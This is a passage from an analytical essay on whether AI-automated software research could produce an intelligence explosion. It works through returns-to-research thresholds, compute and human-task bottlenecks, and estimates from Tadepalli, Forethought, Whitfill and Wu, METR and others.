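Their middle value of 1.2 for r is proportional to the factor of two they use for better capabilities, because all their later corrections change r by a percentage. Using the 2.5 from studies of human productivity would raise the middle value to 1.5. Using the 1.7 from toy experiments, the evidence they say they give more weight, would lower it to 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold. The factor of two also halves the recent doubling time of software in their simulation, from six months to three.

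Because the value of better capabilities is so speculative, they also estimate r from running efficiency alone. They again start from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition, but reduce it to about 1 because training efficiency may improve up to twice as fast as running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability, which they consider broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2.

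But the two figures aren't comparable, because the efficiency-only estimate leaves out the three corrections that cut the main estimate by 70%, from about 4 to 1.2. The same cut would reduce the efficiency-only range to between 0.3 and 0.6, well below the threshold. With these corrections, running more copies on the same hardware would probably not be enough to sustain an explosion, and an r above 1 depends on better AI systems doing much more research.

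## When research also needs computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies often use a large part of their computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, an AI workforce needs only the chips it runs on. If it also needs chips for experiments and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the workforce may halve the number of experiments per researcher. Tadepalli leaves this out, so his conditions don't cover cases where a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

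### Experiments that get no cheaper

Let E stand for the number of experiments that researchers can run per month. A common way to combine two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each to a power and multiplies them:

research effort = L^a × E^(1−a)

The weight a is the percentage by which research effort rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. One way to guess it is to ask AI researchers how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of the computing power. If they say 2.5 times slower, computing power has a weight of 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, and a is the remaining 0.6.

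Research effort now takes the place of L in Jones's law. If E is fixed and the AI workforce is proportional to software efficiency A, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(aλ−β)

By the same steps as before, growth speeds up if

a × r > 1

With r = 1.4 and a = 0.6, the product ra is 0.84, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 8% longer than the last. If labour were the only input, each doubling would take about 18% less time than the last. For progress to speed up, r must exceed 1/a, which is about 1.67 when a is 0.6, 2 when a is a half and 3 when a is a third.

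Better software can also reduce the computing power that each experiment needs. If doubling A halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs are then proportional to A, so research effort is proportional to A^a × A^(1−a), which equals A. The threshold condition is therefore the original one, r > 1.

There are cases in between. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of experiments e times. The condition becomes

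r × (a + (1−a) × e) > 1

With r = 1.4 and a = 0.6, e has to be above 0.29, which means each doubling of software efficiency has to cut the computing power needed per experiment by only about 18%.

### Labour-only and all-input returns

The r in these conditions is the return to research effort as a whole when staff and experiments grow together. The two grew roughly together in the past, but they won't when an AI workforce grows on fixed hardware.

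For example, suppose a company's research staff doubles once a year and its experiments double twice a year. If a is 0.6, research effort doubles 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 times a year. If r for all inputs is also 1.4, software efficiency doubles 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times a year. The same history gives three different values for the returns to research.

| What the calculation counts as research input | Software doublings per doubling of that input |
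|---|---|
| Staff only, while experiments also grow | 1.96 |
| Staff and experiments together | 1.4 |
| Staff only, with experiments held fixed | 0.84 |

The first figure includes progress that came from extra chips rather than from researchers. It is the easiest to calculate because researchers are easier to count than experiments, but here it is more than twice the figure relevant to an AI workforce on fixed hardware.

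Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues' work on research productivity measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. The value of r is therefore lower for labour alone than for all inputs. Eth and Davidson halved their estimate of r for this reason, which amounts to setting a at 0.5. Multiplying an r that has already been corrected in this way by a would apply the correction twice.

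### A cap on the speed-up from labour

The Cobb-Douglas form implies a fairly mild bottleneck. With a = 0.6 and no duplicated work, a thousand times as many researchers with the same computing power still make progress 63 times as fast, and a large enough workforce can reach any speed. If researchers can't replace experiments so easily, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress.

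The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its computing power per researcher by σ%. If wages double relative to that price, the company uses four times as much computing per researcher when σ is 2 and twice as much when σ is 1. When σ is 0, computing per researcher stays the same, because every researcher needs a fixed amount. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1.

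A more general formula covers all these cases:

research effort = (a × L^ρ + (1−a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. In that case, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the workforce L grows. If we set today's L and E to 1 and hold E fixed, research effort approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ) as L grows but never exceeds it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, illustrates the cap with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2. These values give a cap of 0.5 to the power −5, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. Epoch AI had based its argument on a ρ of −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing. At that value the cap is about 6. Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which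 puts the cap between about 2 and 100.

The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour at several values of ρ, with a = 0.5, λ = 1 and no reduction in the computing power each experiment needs.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour | Value r must then exceed for progress to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | No limit | 2 |
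| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times | 3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times | 5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times | 17 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 1,001 |

The last column follows from the condition a × r > 1, because a is no longer constant. When ρ is −0.2, 1% more labour raises research effort by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.2% once the workforce is a thousand times as large. Cunningham and colleagues describe this effect as a weakening link from AI capabilities to software improvements.

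Progress therefore stops accelerating long before its speed gets near the cap. With ρ = −0.2 and r = 3, acceleration ends when labour reaches 32 times today's level, at which point research effort has risen only about fourfold. If full automation raised research labour a thousandfold at once, progress would jump to ten times its old speed, then slow down unless r was above 5.

Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 and that computing power is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. It bases this partly on a graph where the speed-ups for these values look similar until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But the threshold depends on the slopes of the curves, which diverge much earlier than the speed-ups do. If experiments kept needing as much computing power, a ρ of −0.2 would be a serious obstacle from the start.

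The cap also depends on how scarce labour is today. If labour's initial weight were two thirds instead of a half, the cap at ρ = −0.2 would be 243 times today's pace, and if it were one third, the cap would be under 8 times. One online commenter imagined a company with today's chips but only one slow employee. Under the same formula, that company could never exceed a fixed multiple of what its employee achieves, although hiring a normal staff might take it past that limit.

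As software improves, AI researchers need fewer chips to run, so a developer could also move some of their chips to experiments. This would help only up to a point. If experiments already use half the chips, moving over all the rest would only double the number available for experiments.

### Do the economic estimates apply to AI research?

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in factories. The economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also cover periods of only about a year, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might find such methods in weeks.

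The economic studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not better or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. These are guesses from a very small group, but a large gain is plausible because the work depends so much on choosing the right idea.

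Forethought also considers the caps on the speed-up implausibly low. Researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design each one better and optimise every part of the software. It therefore finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. These estimates come from thinking through the possibilities and talking to AI researchers, and nobody has tested them. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low cap.

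It estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite limited computing power. An explosion here means effective computing power for training grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory estimates with data from AI companies. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared changes in research computing per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing. If companies choose the cheapest mix of employees and computing, the slope of this relationship is σ.

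Their first model uses research computing power as the input and estimates σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so computing and labour are easy substitutes. The second model instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments comparable in scale to the largest training runs, and estimates σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

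The same spending suggests that staff and computing are substitutes in the first model and complements in the second. Over the period, the share of research costs spent on staff fell. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, so in the first model the companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting cheaper. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, so in the second model the growing share went to the input that was getting more expensive.

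The second model depends on research computing, for which the data are weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed that research computing was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It also puts the same series on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's very close fit to the data is not evidence that the model is right.

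An online commenter also pointed out that their method implies OpenAI's research computing was worth about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. An error like this would not affect the estimate of σ if it were unrelated to wages and computing prices, but nobody knows whether it is.

The second estimate also has an implausible consequence. At σ = 0, unlimited AI labour would not speed up research at all. Even at σ = 0.74, which is two standard errors above the estimate when the standard errors allow for noise in the data, unlimited AI labour could speed up research by a factor of only about 7 with a equal to 0.5.

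Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different samples and assumptions. The second model always gave a σ close to or below zero. The first model's estimates ranged from 1.49, using only data since 2020, to 2.77, except that a different measure of computing prices gave 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 and the first model's other estimates are above 1.

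They conclude that if substitution is poor (σ below 1) and the number of experiments is fixed, lasting acceleration requires φ above 1, where φ is 1 − β. Research effort approaches a cap and eventually becomes nearly constant, so the speed of progress, dA/dt, is then proportional to A^φ. The same condition applies to a fixed human staff, because further growth in the AI workforce adds almost no research effort.

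### The reply that φ above 0 is enough

Forethought objects that chips matter for research only because they run experiments, and better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Both research labor and the number of experiments would therefore grow during a software intelligence explosion.

The calculation is short. Let F(E, L) be research effort. Doubling both inputs doubles F, whatever the value of σ. If E₀ and L₀ are the inputs at A = 1 and software raises both in proportion to A, then

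F(A × E₀, A × L₀) = A × F(E₀, L₀)

Putting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δ × A^φ × [A × F(E₀, L₀)]^λ = constant × A^(φ+λ)

Progress accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, which is again the condition r > 1. If λ is 1, any φ above 0 is enough. The condition no longer depends on σ, which measures how easily researchers and experiments can replace each other, because the number of experiments per researcher never changes.

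| How researchers and experiments combine | Condition if experiments get no cheaper | Condition if they get cheaper in proportion to A |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r > 1 in the long run | r > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | a × r > 1 | r > 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ > 1, or β < 0 | r > 1 |

Software may not improve both inputs equally. The number of experiments depends mainly on training efficiency and the number of AI researchers on running efficiency, and the two could grow at different rates. With complements, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines the pace. If each doubling of software efficiency brings e doublings of experiments, and e is below 1, the condition is

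e × r > 1

At r = 1.4, e has to be above 0.71, so each doubling of software efficiency must cut the computing power each experiment needs by about 39%, compared with 18% in the Cobb-Douglas case.

The reply also affects the first of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If software makes experiments cheaper, the price of useful research computing fell faster than chip prices suggest. In an online discussion of their work, adjusting for this by assuming that software efficiency doubles every eight months lowered σ to 0.89, the same value as in their alternative version. But if this adjustment is right, a σ below 1 doesn't prevent an explosion, because the number of experiments grows too. The first model therefore allows an explosion with or without the adjustment if r is high enough, while the second rules one out for any positive β.

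### Must experiments grow with the largest training runs?

In the second model, experiments are useful only if they keep pace with the largest training run, so better software doesn't increase their number. Suppose a developer's research chips can run 100 experiments a month, each using 1% of the computing power of its largest training run. When software efficiency doubles, each experiment achieves what once took twice the computing power. But the largest run benefits equally, so an experiment of the same relative size still takes as many chips, and the developer can still run only 100 a month. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and say the limited data suggest that an explosion on fixed hardware is impossible if experiments have to keep pace with the largest run. They consider it unclear whether experiments have to do so.

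Small experiments can be misleading. For example, a developer that tested the transformer only with little computing power could have underrated it. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs to much larger ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these methods.

Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments were not the main limit on software progress over the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer such experiments were possible, yet software progress did not slow down. This is fairly good evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because some of the measured progress may itself have depended on growing computing power.

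Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If AI researchers extrapolate no better than people, this factor stays constant and has no effect on the condition. If they keep improving, the same hardware can run a growing number of useful experiments, and the condition e × r > 1 applies.

A developer might also, for a while, use better software only to train equally capable models with less computing power. Near-frontier experiments would then need less computing power too, but the workforce would grow only through additional copies. If doubling training efficiency allows just 41% more copies, as when developers use the whole gain to shrink their models, labour becomes the slower-growing input and r has to exceed 2.

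Better judgement about which experiments to run would have a similar effect to making experiments need less computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement separately from programming skill. An AI model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI system always wrote and ran the code. There were eight research tasks, and each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two people with relevant research experience tried each task, and the best of their attempts was the standard for comparison.

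These experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but the final scores show no acceleration.

Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. If these efficiency gains are the only source of additional experiments, e is about 1.5 on the recent trend and 0.32 on the older one. At r = 1.4, the threshold for e is 0.71 when the research inputs are complements, so the recent trend is above the threshold and the older one is below it. Both estimates of e are probably too high for fixed hardware, because developers trained the newer models with more computing power as well as better software.

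Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Since every experiment ran on one chip, the tasks can't test whether AI researchers are better than people at predicting which small-scale results will hold in the largest training runs.

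## When some research tasks still need humans

Tasks that still need humans can hold back a growing AI workforce, just as experiments can. For example, AI systems might write all of a company's code and run all of its tests, but still need people to decide which large training run to pay for. The human staff doesn't grow when software improves, so tasks like this could limit how fast the rest of the research goes. In Whitfill and Wu's mixed workforce, AI could do every task that people did, so people could delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

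### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as many tasks that all contribute to new ideas. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can only partly make up for too little work on another. For example, writing training code faster does little to help a team that has run out of ideas worth coding.

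The model builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the slow industries. Aghion and colleagues conclude that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth. In research, this Baumol effect means that human tasks take up a growing share of each project as AI gets faster at the other tasks.

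Suppose a project consists of nine weeks of work that AI can do and one week that needs a person. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes a week, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

This example assumes that every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions. A more general formula uses the elasticity of substitution σ, which now measures how easily work on one task replaces work on another. Let u be the share of tasks that need people, H the human staff and X the AI workforce in researcher-equivalents. If people do only the tasks that AI can't do, then

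research effort = [(1−u)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + u^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the first term in the bracket shrinks towards zero as X grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = H / u^(1/(1−σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| Share of tasks that need people | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
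|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

If a tenth of the tasks need people, the whole staff can concentrate on that tenth, which gives the factor of 10 in the first column. At σ = 0.5, plentiful AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for scarce human work, which gives another factor of 10.

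### A fixed human share

As long as u stays constant, the ceiling on research effort is fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth must eventually slow, even if r is very large.

For example, suppose 100 people work alongside AI systems that do the work of 900 more, a tenth of the tasks need people, and σ is 0.5. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, then r is 5, as for chip density. The last column shows what would happen if AI could do every task, with the same starting research effort.

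| Doublings of software efficiency | AI workforce | Research effort | Growth rate (start = 1) | Growth rate under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 3,100 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 28,800 | 7,800 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 922,000 | 9,900 | 2.5 | 256 |
| 20 | 944 million | 10,000 | 0.6 | 65,536 |

Progress accelerates for about five doublings and then slows. By the twentieth doubling, almost a billion AI researchers add practically nothing, because 100 people can't keep up with the tasks that only humans can do. A higher r would delay and soften the slowdown, but the growth rate could never reach ten times its starting value.

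One more round of automation doesn't change this. Cutting the human share from 10% to 5% would quadruple the ceiling at σ = 0.5, and progress would speed up for a time before fading again. Aghion and colleagues call this a level effect, meaning that technology ends up further ahead than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate is the same.

All this assumes that σ is below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition for acceleration is that r times the automated share of tasks exceeds 1, just as for experiments in the Cobb-Douglas case. At r = 1.5, automating just over two thirds of the tasks would be enough. If σ is above 1, people aren't essential. Aghion and colleagues think σ below 1 is the natural case to study, partly because a σ above 1 would let ordinary investment in machines produce explosive growth without new automation.

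### A human share that keeps shrinking

If AI instead takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed staff has about 11% more people per remaining task each year. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort then rises by about 23% a year, so in the long run the fixed staff achieves as much as one that grows by 23% a year with no further automation. Technology can therefore keep growing exponentially without any hiring, even though ideas get harder to find.

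Erdil and Besiroglu note that Baumol effects help explain how growth stayed steady while automation spread through the economy. In this version of the model, however, the pace of automation is set outside the model, so faster research doesn't lead to the next task being automated any sooner.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) names three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field of research: the share of tasks it does, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. In Tadepalli's model, software progress drives the first two, which closes the feedback loop, while the human staff and the stock of chips stay fixed.

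### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli uses "efficiency" for the research that each unit of hardware does on tasks AI can already do. It grows as software improves, which makes the AI workforce

X = k × A^η

This is the conversion exponent η again, but now it applies only to the automated tasks. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. The share that still needs people shrinks as software improves:

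u = A^(−μ)

The exponent μ (mu) is the percentage by which the human-only share falls when A rises by 1%. If μ is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts that share by 29%.

Research effort now has two upper limits. It can't exceed the total workforce, H + X, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. It also can't exceed the human ceiling, which becomes

H / u^(1/(1−σ)) = H × A^(μ/(1−σ))

In the long run, research effort grows in proportion to whichever limit rises more slowly. Putting each limit into Jones's law gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λη−β) in one case and A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β) in the other. For progress to keep accelerating, both exponents must be positive:

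λη > β

λμ > (1−σ) × β

The first is the condition for full automation with a conversion exponent. The second requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough. The second condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, because plentiful AI work then compensates better for scarce human work.

Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives two kinds of returns, each with a threshold of 1. Efficiency returns, λη/β, measure how many times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of research effort. Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), measure the same for the human ceiling. The examples below use λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5.

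| η | μ | Fall in human-only share per doubling of A | Efficiency returns | Capability returns | Long-run time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% | 2 | 2 | 71% as long |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16% | 2 | 1 | Equally long |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7% | 2 | 0.4 | 123% as long |
| 4 | 0.1 | 7% | 8 | 0.4 | 123% as long |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.8 | 2 | 107% as long |
| 0.4 | 2 | 75% | 0.8 | 8 | 107% as long |

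Efficiency grows four times as fast in the fourth row as in the third, but the long-run result is the same because the human tasks limit the overall pace, which is again the Baumol effect.

The last two rows show that rapid automation alone is not enough. In the earlier example, there are 900 AI researchers and 100 people. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, every task gets the same amount of work. If AI then learns to do 99% of them without becoming more efficient, the same 900 have to cover more tasks. People would do better to go back to helping with tasks that AI can do, and total research effort stays at 1,000. Aghion and colleagues describe the same effect in the wider economy, where a fixed stock of machines is spread over more tasks. Only gains in efficiency add AI researchers, so Tadepalli compares them to population growth.

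### No date of full automation

The human-only share never reaches zero in this model. In the first row of the table, it falls from 100% to about 3% over ten doublings of software efficiency and to 0.1% over twenty. Software efficiency still becomes infinite in finite time whenever both conditions hold. An acceleration can therefore start even if AI never takes over the last task, so a forecaster doesn't have to know when full automation will happen.

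This simplification assumes that μ stays constant. If people are always needed for the last 1% of tasks, the second condition eventually fails. But at σ = 0.5, the ceiling would be 10,000 times what the human staff could do alone, so a field could accelerate enormously before the last tasks stopped it. With fixed proportions between tasks, the limit would be only 100 times.

The assumption also fails if AI learns every task. The second condition then disappears and only η × r > 1 remains. Tadepalli says his model is unsuitable for that situation. Some experts expect AI to come close to it within a few years.

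### What the recent record implies

Like r, the two kinds of returns are ratios of growth rates if research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli estimates them from six inputs. The growth rates are continuous, with the yearly factor in brackets.

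| Input | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency at fixed tasks | 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 a year (2.4-fold) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of the length of tasks AI can do | 1.93 a year (6.9-fold) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Part of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index k, which describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
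| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

Efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling. Capability returns are much higher, at 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the human ceiling about 11-fold. The 3.45 figure is, apart from rounding, the product of the third, fourth and fifth inputs divided by 0.39 × 0.86.

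To allow for error, he drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The 95% intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. The choice of ranges also affects the median of capability returns, which is 2.01 in the simulation instead of 3.45 because his ranges for σ and k extend further below their middle values than above them.

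He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

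The rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. The estimate from falling running costs, 1.17 a year, gets half the weight, and three estimates from training get one sixth each. Two of the training estimates are close to 1, but the third is only 0.09. It comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. Efficiency returns would be 1.24 if the other two training estimates shared its weight, and about 0.1 if it were the only estimate used. The low estimate is hard to dismiss when hardware is fixed, because training runs could no longer keep growing as they did in those years.

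The staff figure matters just as much. Tadepalli uses headcounts at leading companies since late 2022, but research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. The sector-wide figure would put efficiency returns at about 4.4, far outside his interval. A much smaller error in the other direction could also change the answer. He assumes that AI tools added little to research effort over the period, but if they raised its growth from 2.4-fold to just over 2.5-fold a year, efficiency returns would fall below 1.

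Many of the draws in which only capability passes the test could still accelerate for a while. Before the long run, the strength of the loop is roughly a weighted average of the two returns. Efficiency returns are weighted by how much research effort depends on AI labour, and capability returns by how much it depends on human labour. With efficiency returns of 0.8 and capability returns of 3.45, progress accelerates until 1% more human researchers would raise research effort by less than about 0.08%. This ignores the thinning-out of AI labour, which is small once few human tasks remain. The failed condition matters only after that point, and the growth before then could be large.

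Tadepalli also argues that a government that wants to prevent an explosion should restrain efficiency first, because at his middle estimate a 6% cut in efficiency returns would be enough. But at the top of his interval the necessary cut is 60%. The 6% figure is small because his middle estimate is close to 1, so it is weak evidence that the policy would be easy.

### From task lengths to the automated share

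Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research or a record of when AI became able to do each one. Anthropic has rated the automation of 378 categories of its own research work but has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the automated share from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

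To turn the time horizon into a share of research, he assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He weights tasks by the hours they take people, so the automated share is the share of working hours spent on tasks below the horizon. He also assumes that the hours in long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which means each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. With a Pareto exponent of k = 1.31, that fraction is 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%.

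The value of k comes from 96 tasks in METR's test suite that people have completed under timed conditions. The estimate uses the part of the distribution above four hours, which contains only 15 tasks, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Most of METR's longer tasks have no measured human time. The estimate therefore provides no direct evidence about projects that take weeks or months, though those would also have to be automated for research to accelerate itself.

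The estimate of k also depends on the cutoff for long tasks. Starting at two hours instead of four lowers k to 0.73, and starting at one hour lowers it to 0.52. The highest value, 1.87, comes from a METR study of experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, but METR had asked them for tasks of at most two hours. Test designers and study rules shaped the task lengths in both datasets, and both left out most long work. That tends to make both k and capability returns too high.

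A third source, GDPval, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with lengths of up to 605 hours. Its k is 1.34 when measured by number of tasks rather than hours. This appears to support the middle value, but Tadepalli notes that the two measures aren't directly comparable. In an exact Pareto distribution, switching from tasks to hours lowers k by 1, because longer tasks contain more hours, so GDPval's k would be only 0.34. Its tasks have little to do with AI research, but the figure shows how much depends on the longest tasks.

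The next table recalculates capability returns for different values of k and σ, with the other inputs at their middle values.

| Source of k | k | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' own tasks over four hours | 1.87 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| METR tasks over four hours | 1.31 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.45 |
| METR tasks over one hour | 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GDPval, converted to hours | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

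Capability returns stay above 1 in most of these cases, but σ matters as much as k. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. The value of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the whole economy. Using METR's trend since 2019, which has a doubling time of 196 days, would lower every figure in the table by a third.

Requiring a success rate above 50% would shorten the horizon, but the calculation depends only on how fast the horizon grows, and METR's data show the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%.

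A more serious doubt is whether a task's length determines whether AI can do it. METR's tasks have clear goals, automatic scoring and little outside context. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced person only ten minutes, yet an AI system that can write software for days may be unable to do it. If such tasks take up 5% of research hours, the human-only share stops falling at 5%, however long the horizon becomes, and the capability condition fails in the long run. By then, research effort could have reached about 2,200 times what the human staff could do alone if σ is 0.61, but only 20 times if tasks must be done in fixed proportions.

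The measurements support the claim that AI is quickly taking over short, well-defined tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the remaining human work will keep shrinking at the same rate.

### Several research fields at once

Software research doesn't have to meet the threshold alone if better AI also speeds up other research. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research fields in which progress or automation in one field makes researchers in others more productive. Growth in the model becomes explosive if this technological feedback loop and the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research, together outweigh diminishing returns.

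A simplified case with two fields shows how the technological loop works. Suppose AI does all software research and has a weight of a in research on chips, meaning that 1% more AI labour raises research effort there by a%. Suppose also that λ is 1 in both fields, that better chips replace old ones at once, and that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. On a path of steady growth, a 1% larger AI workforce leads to r% better software and a × r_chips% better chips, where r_chips is the returns to chip research. Both gains enlarge the AI workforce, so progress accelerates if

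r + a × r_chips > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, progress on fixed hardware slows down. But if r_chips is 5, as in the record of chip density, a weight of 0.05 in chip research adds 0.25. The sum is then 1.05, so progress accelerates. Each field still has diminishing returns, but AI researchers gain from progress in both.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This result depends on more than software. If hardware is fixed and there is no economic loop, the second term in the condition is zero and r must still exceed 1.

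The 5% figure also needs care, because automating a small share of tasks does little when tasks are strong complements. If AI can do 5% of the tasks in chip research and σ is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort by only about 11%. The loop through chips would then fade as the AI workforce grew, unless AI kept taking over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

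## What measurements say about which side of the threshold AI research is on

The threshold raises two separate questions. The first is whether r would exceed 1 if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The second is whether today's loop, in which people still do much of the work, is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. The answers can differ, because even a field with a high r isn't self-sustaining while AI adds little to its research. Records of human research help mainly with the first question, while evidence on the second has to come from AI companies, which publish little of it.

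### Published values of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, used the number of published papers to approximate the number of researchers, partly because more productive researchers publish more. They fitted Jones's law to these counts and to estimates of software progress. They made a second estimate for language models from OpenAI's staff and computing power. The table compares their results with other published values.

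| Source | Field and method | r (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess, Jones's law fitted to the historical record | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, papers as research input | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
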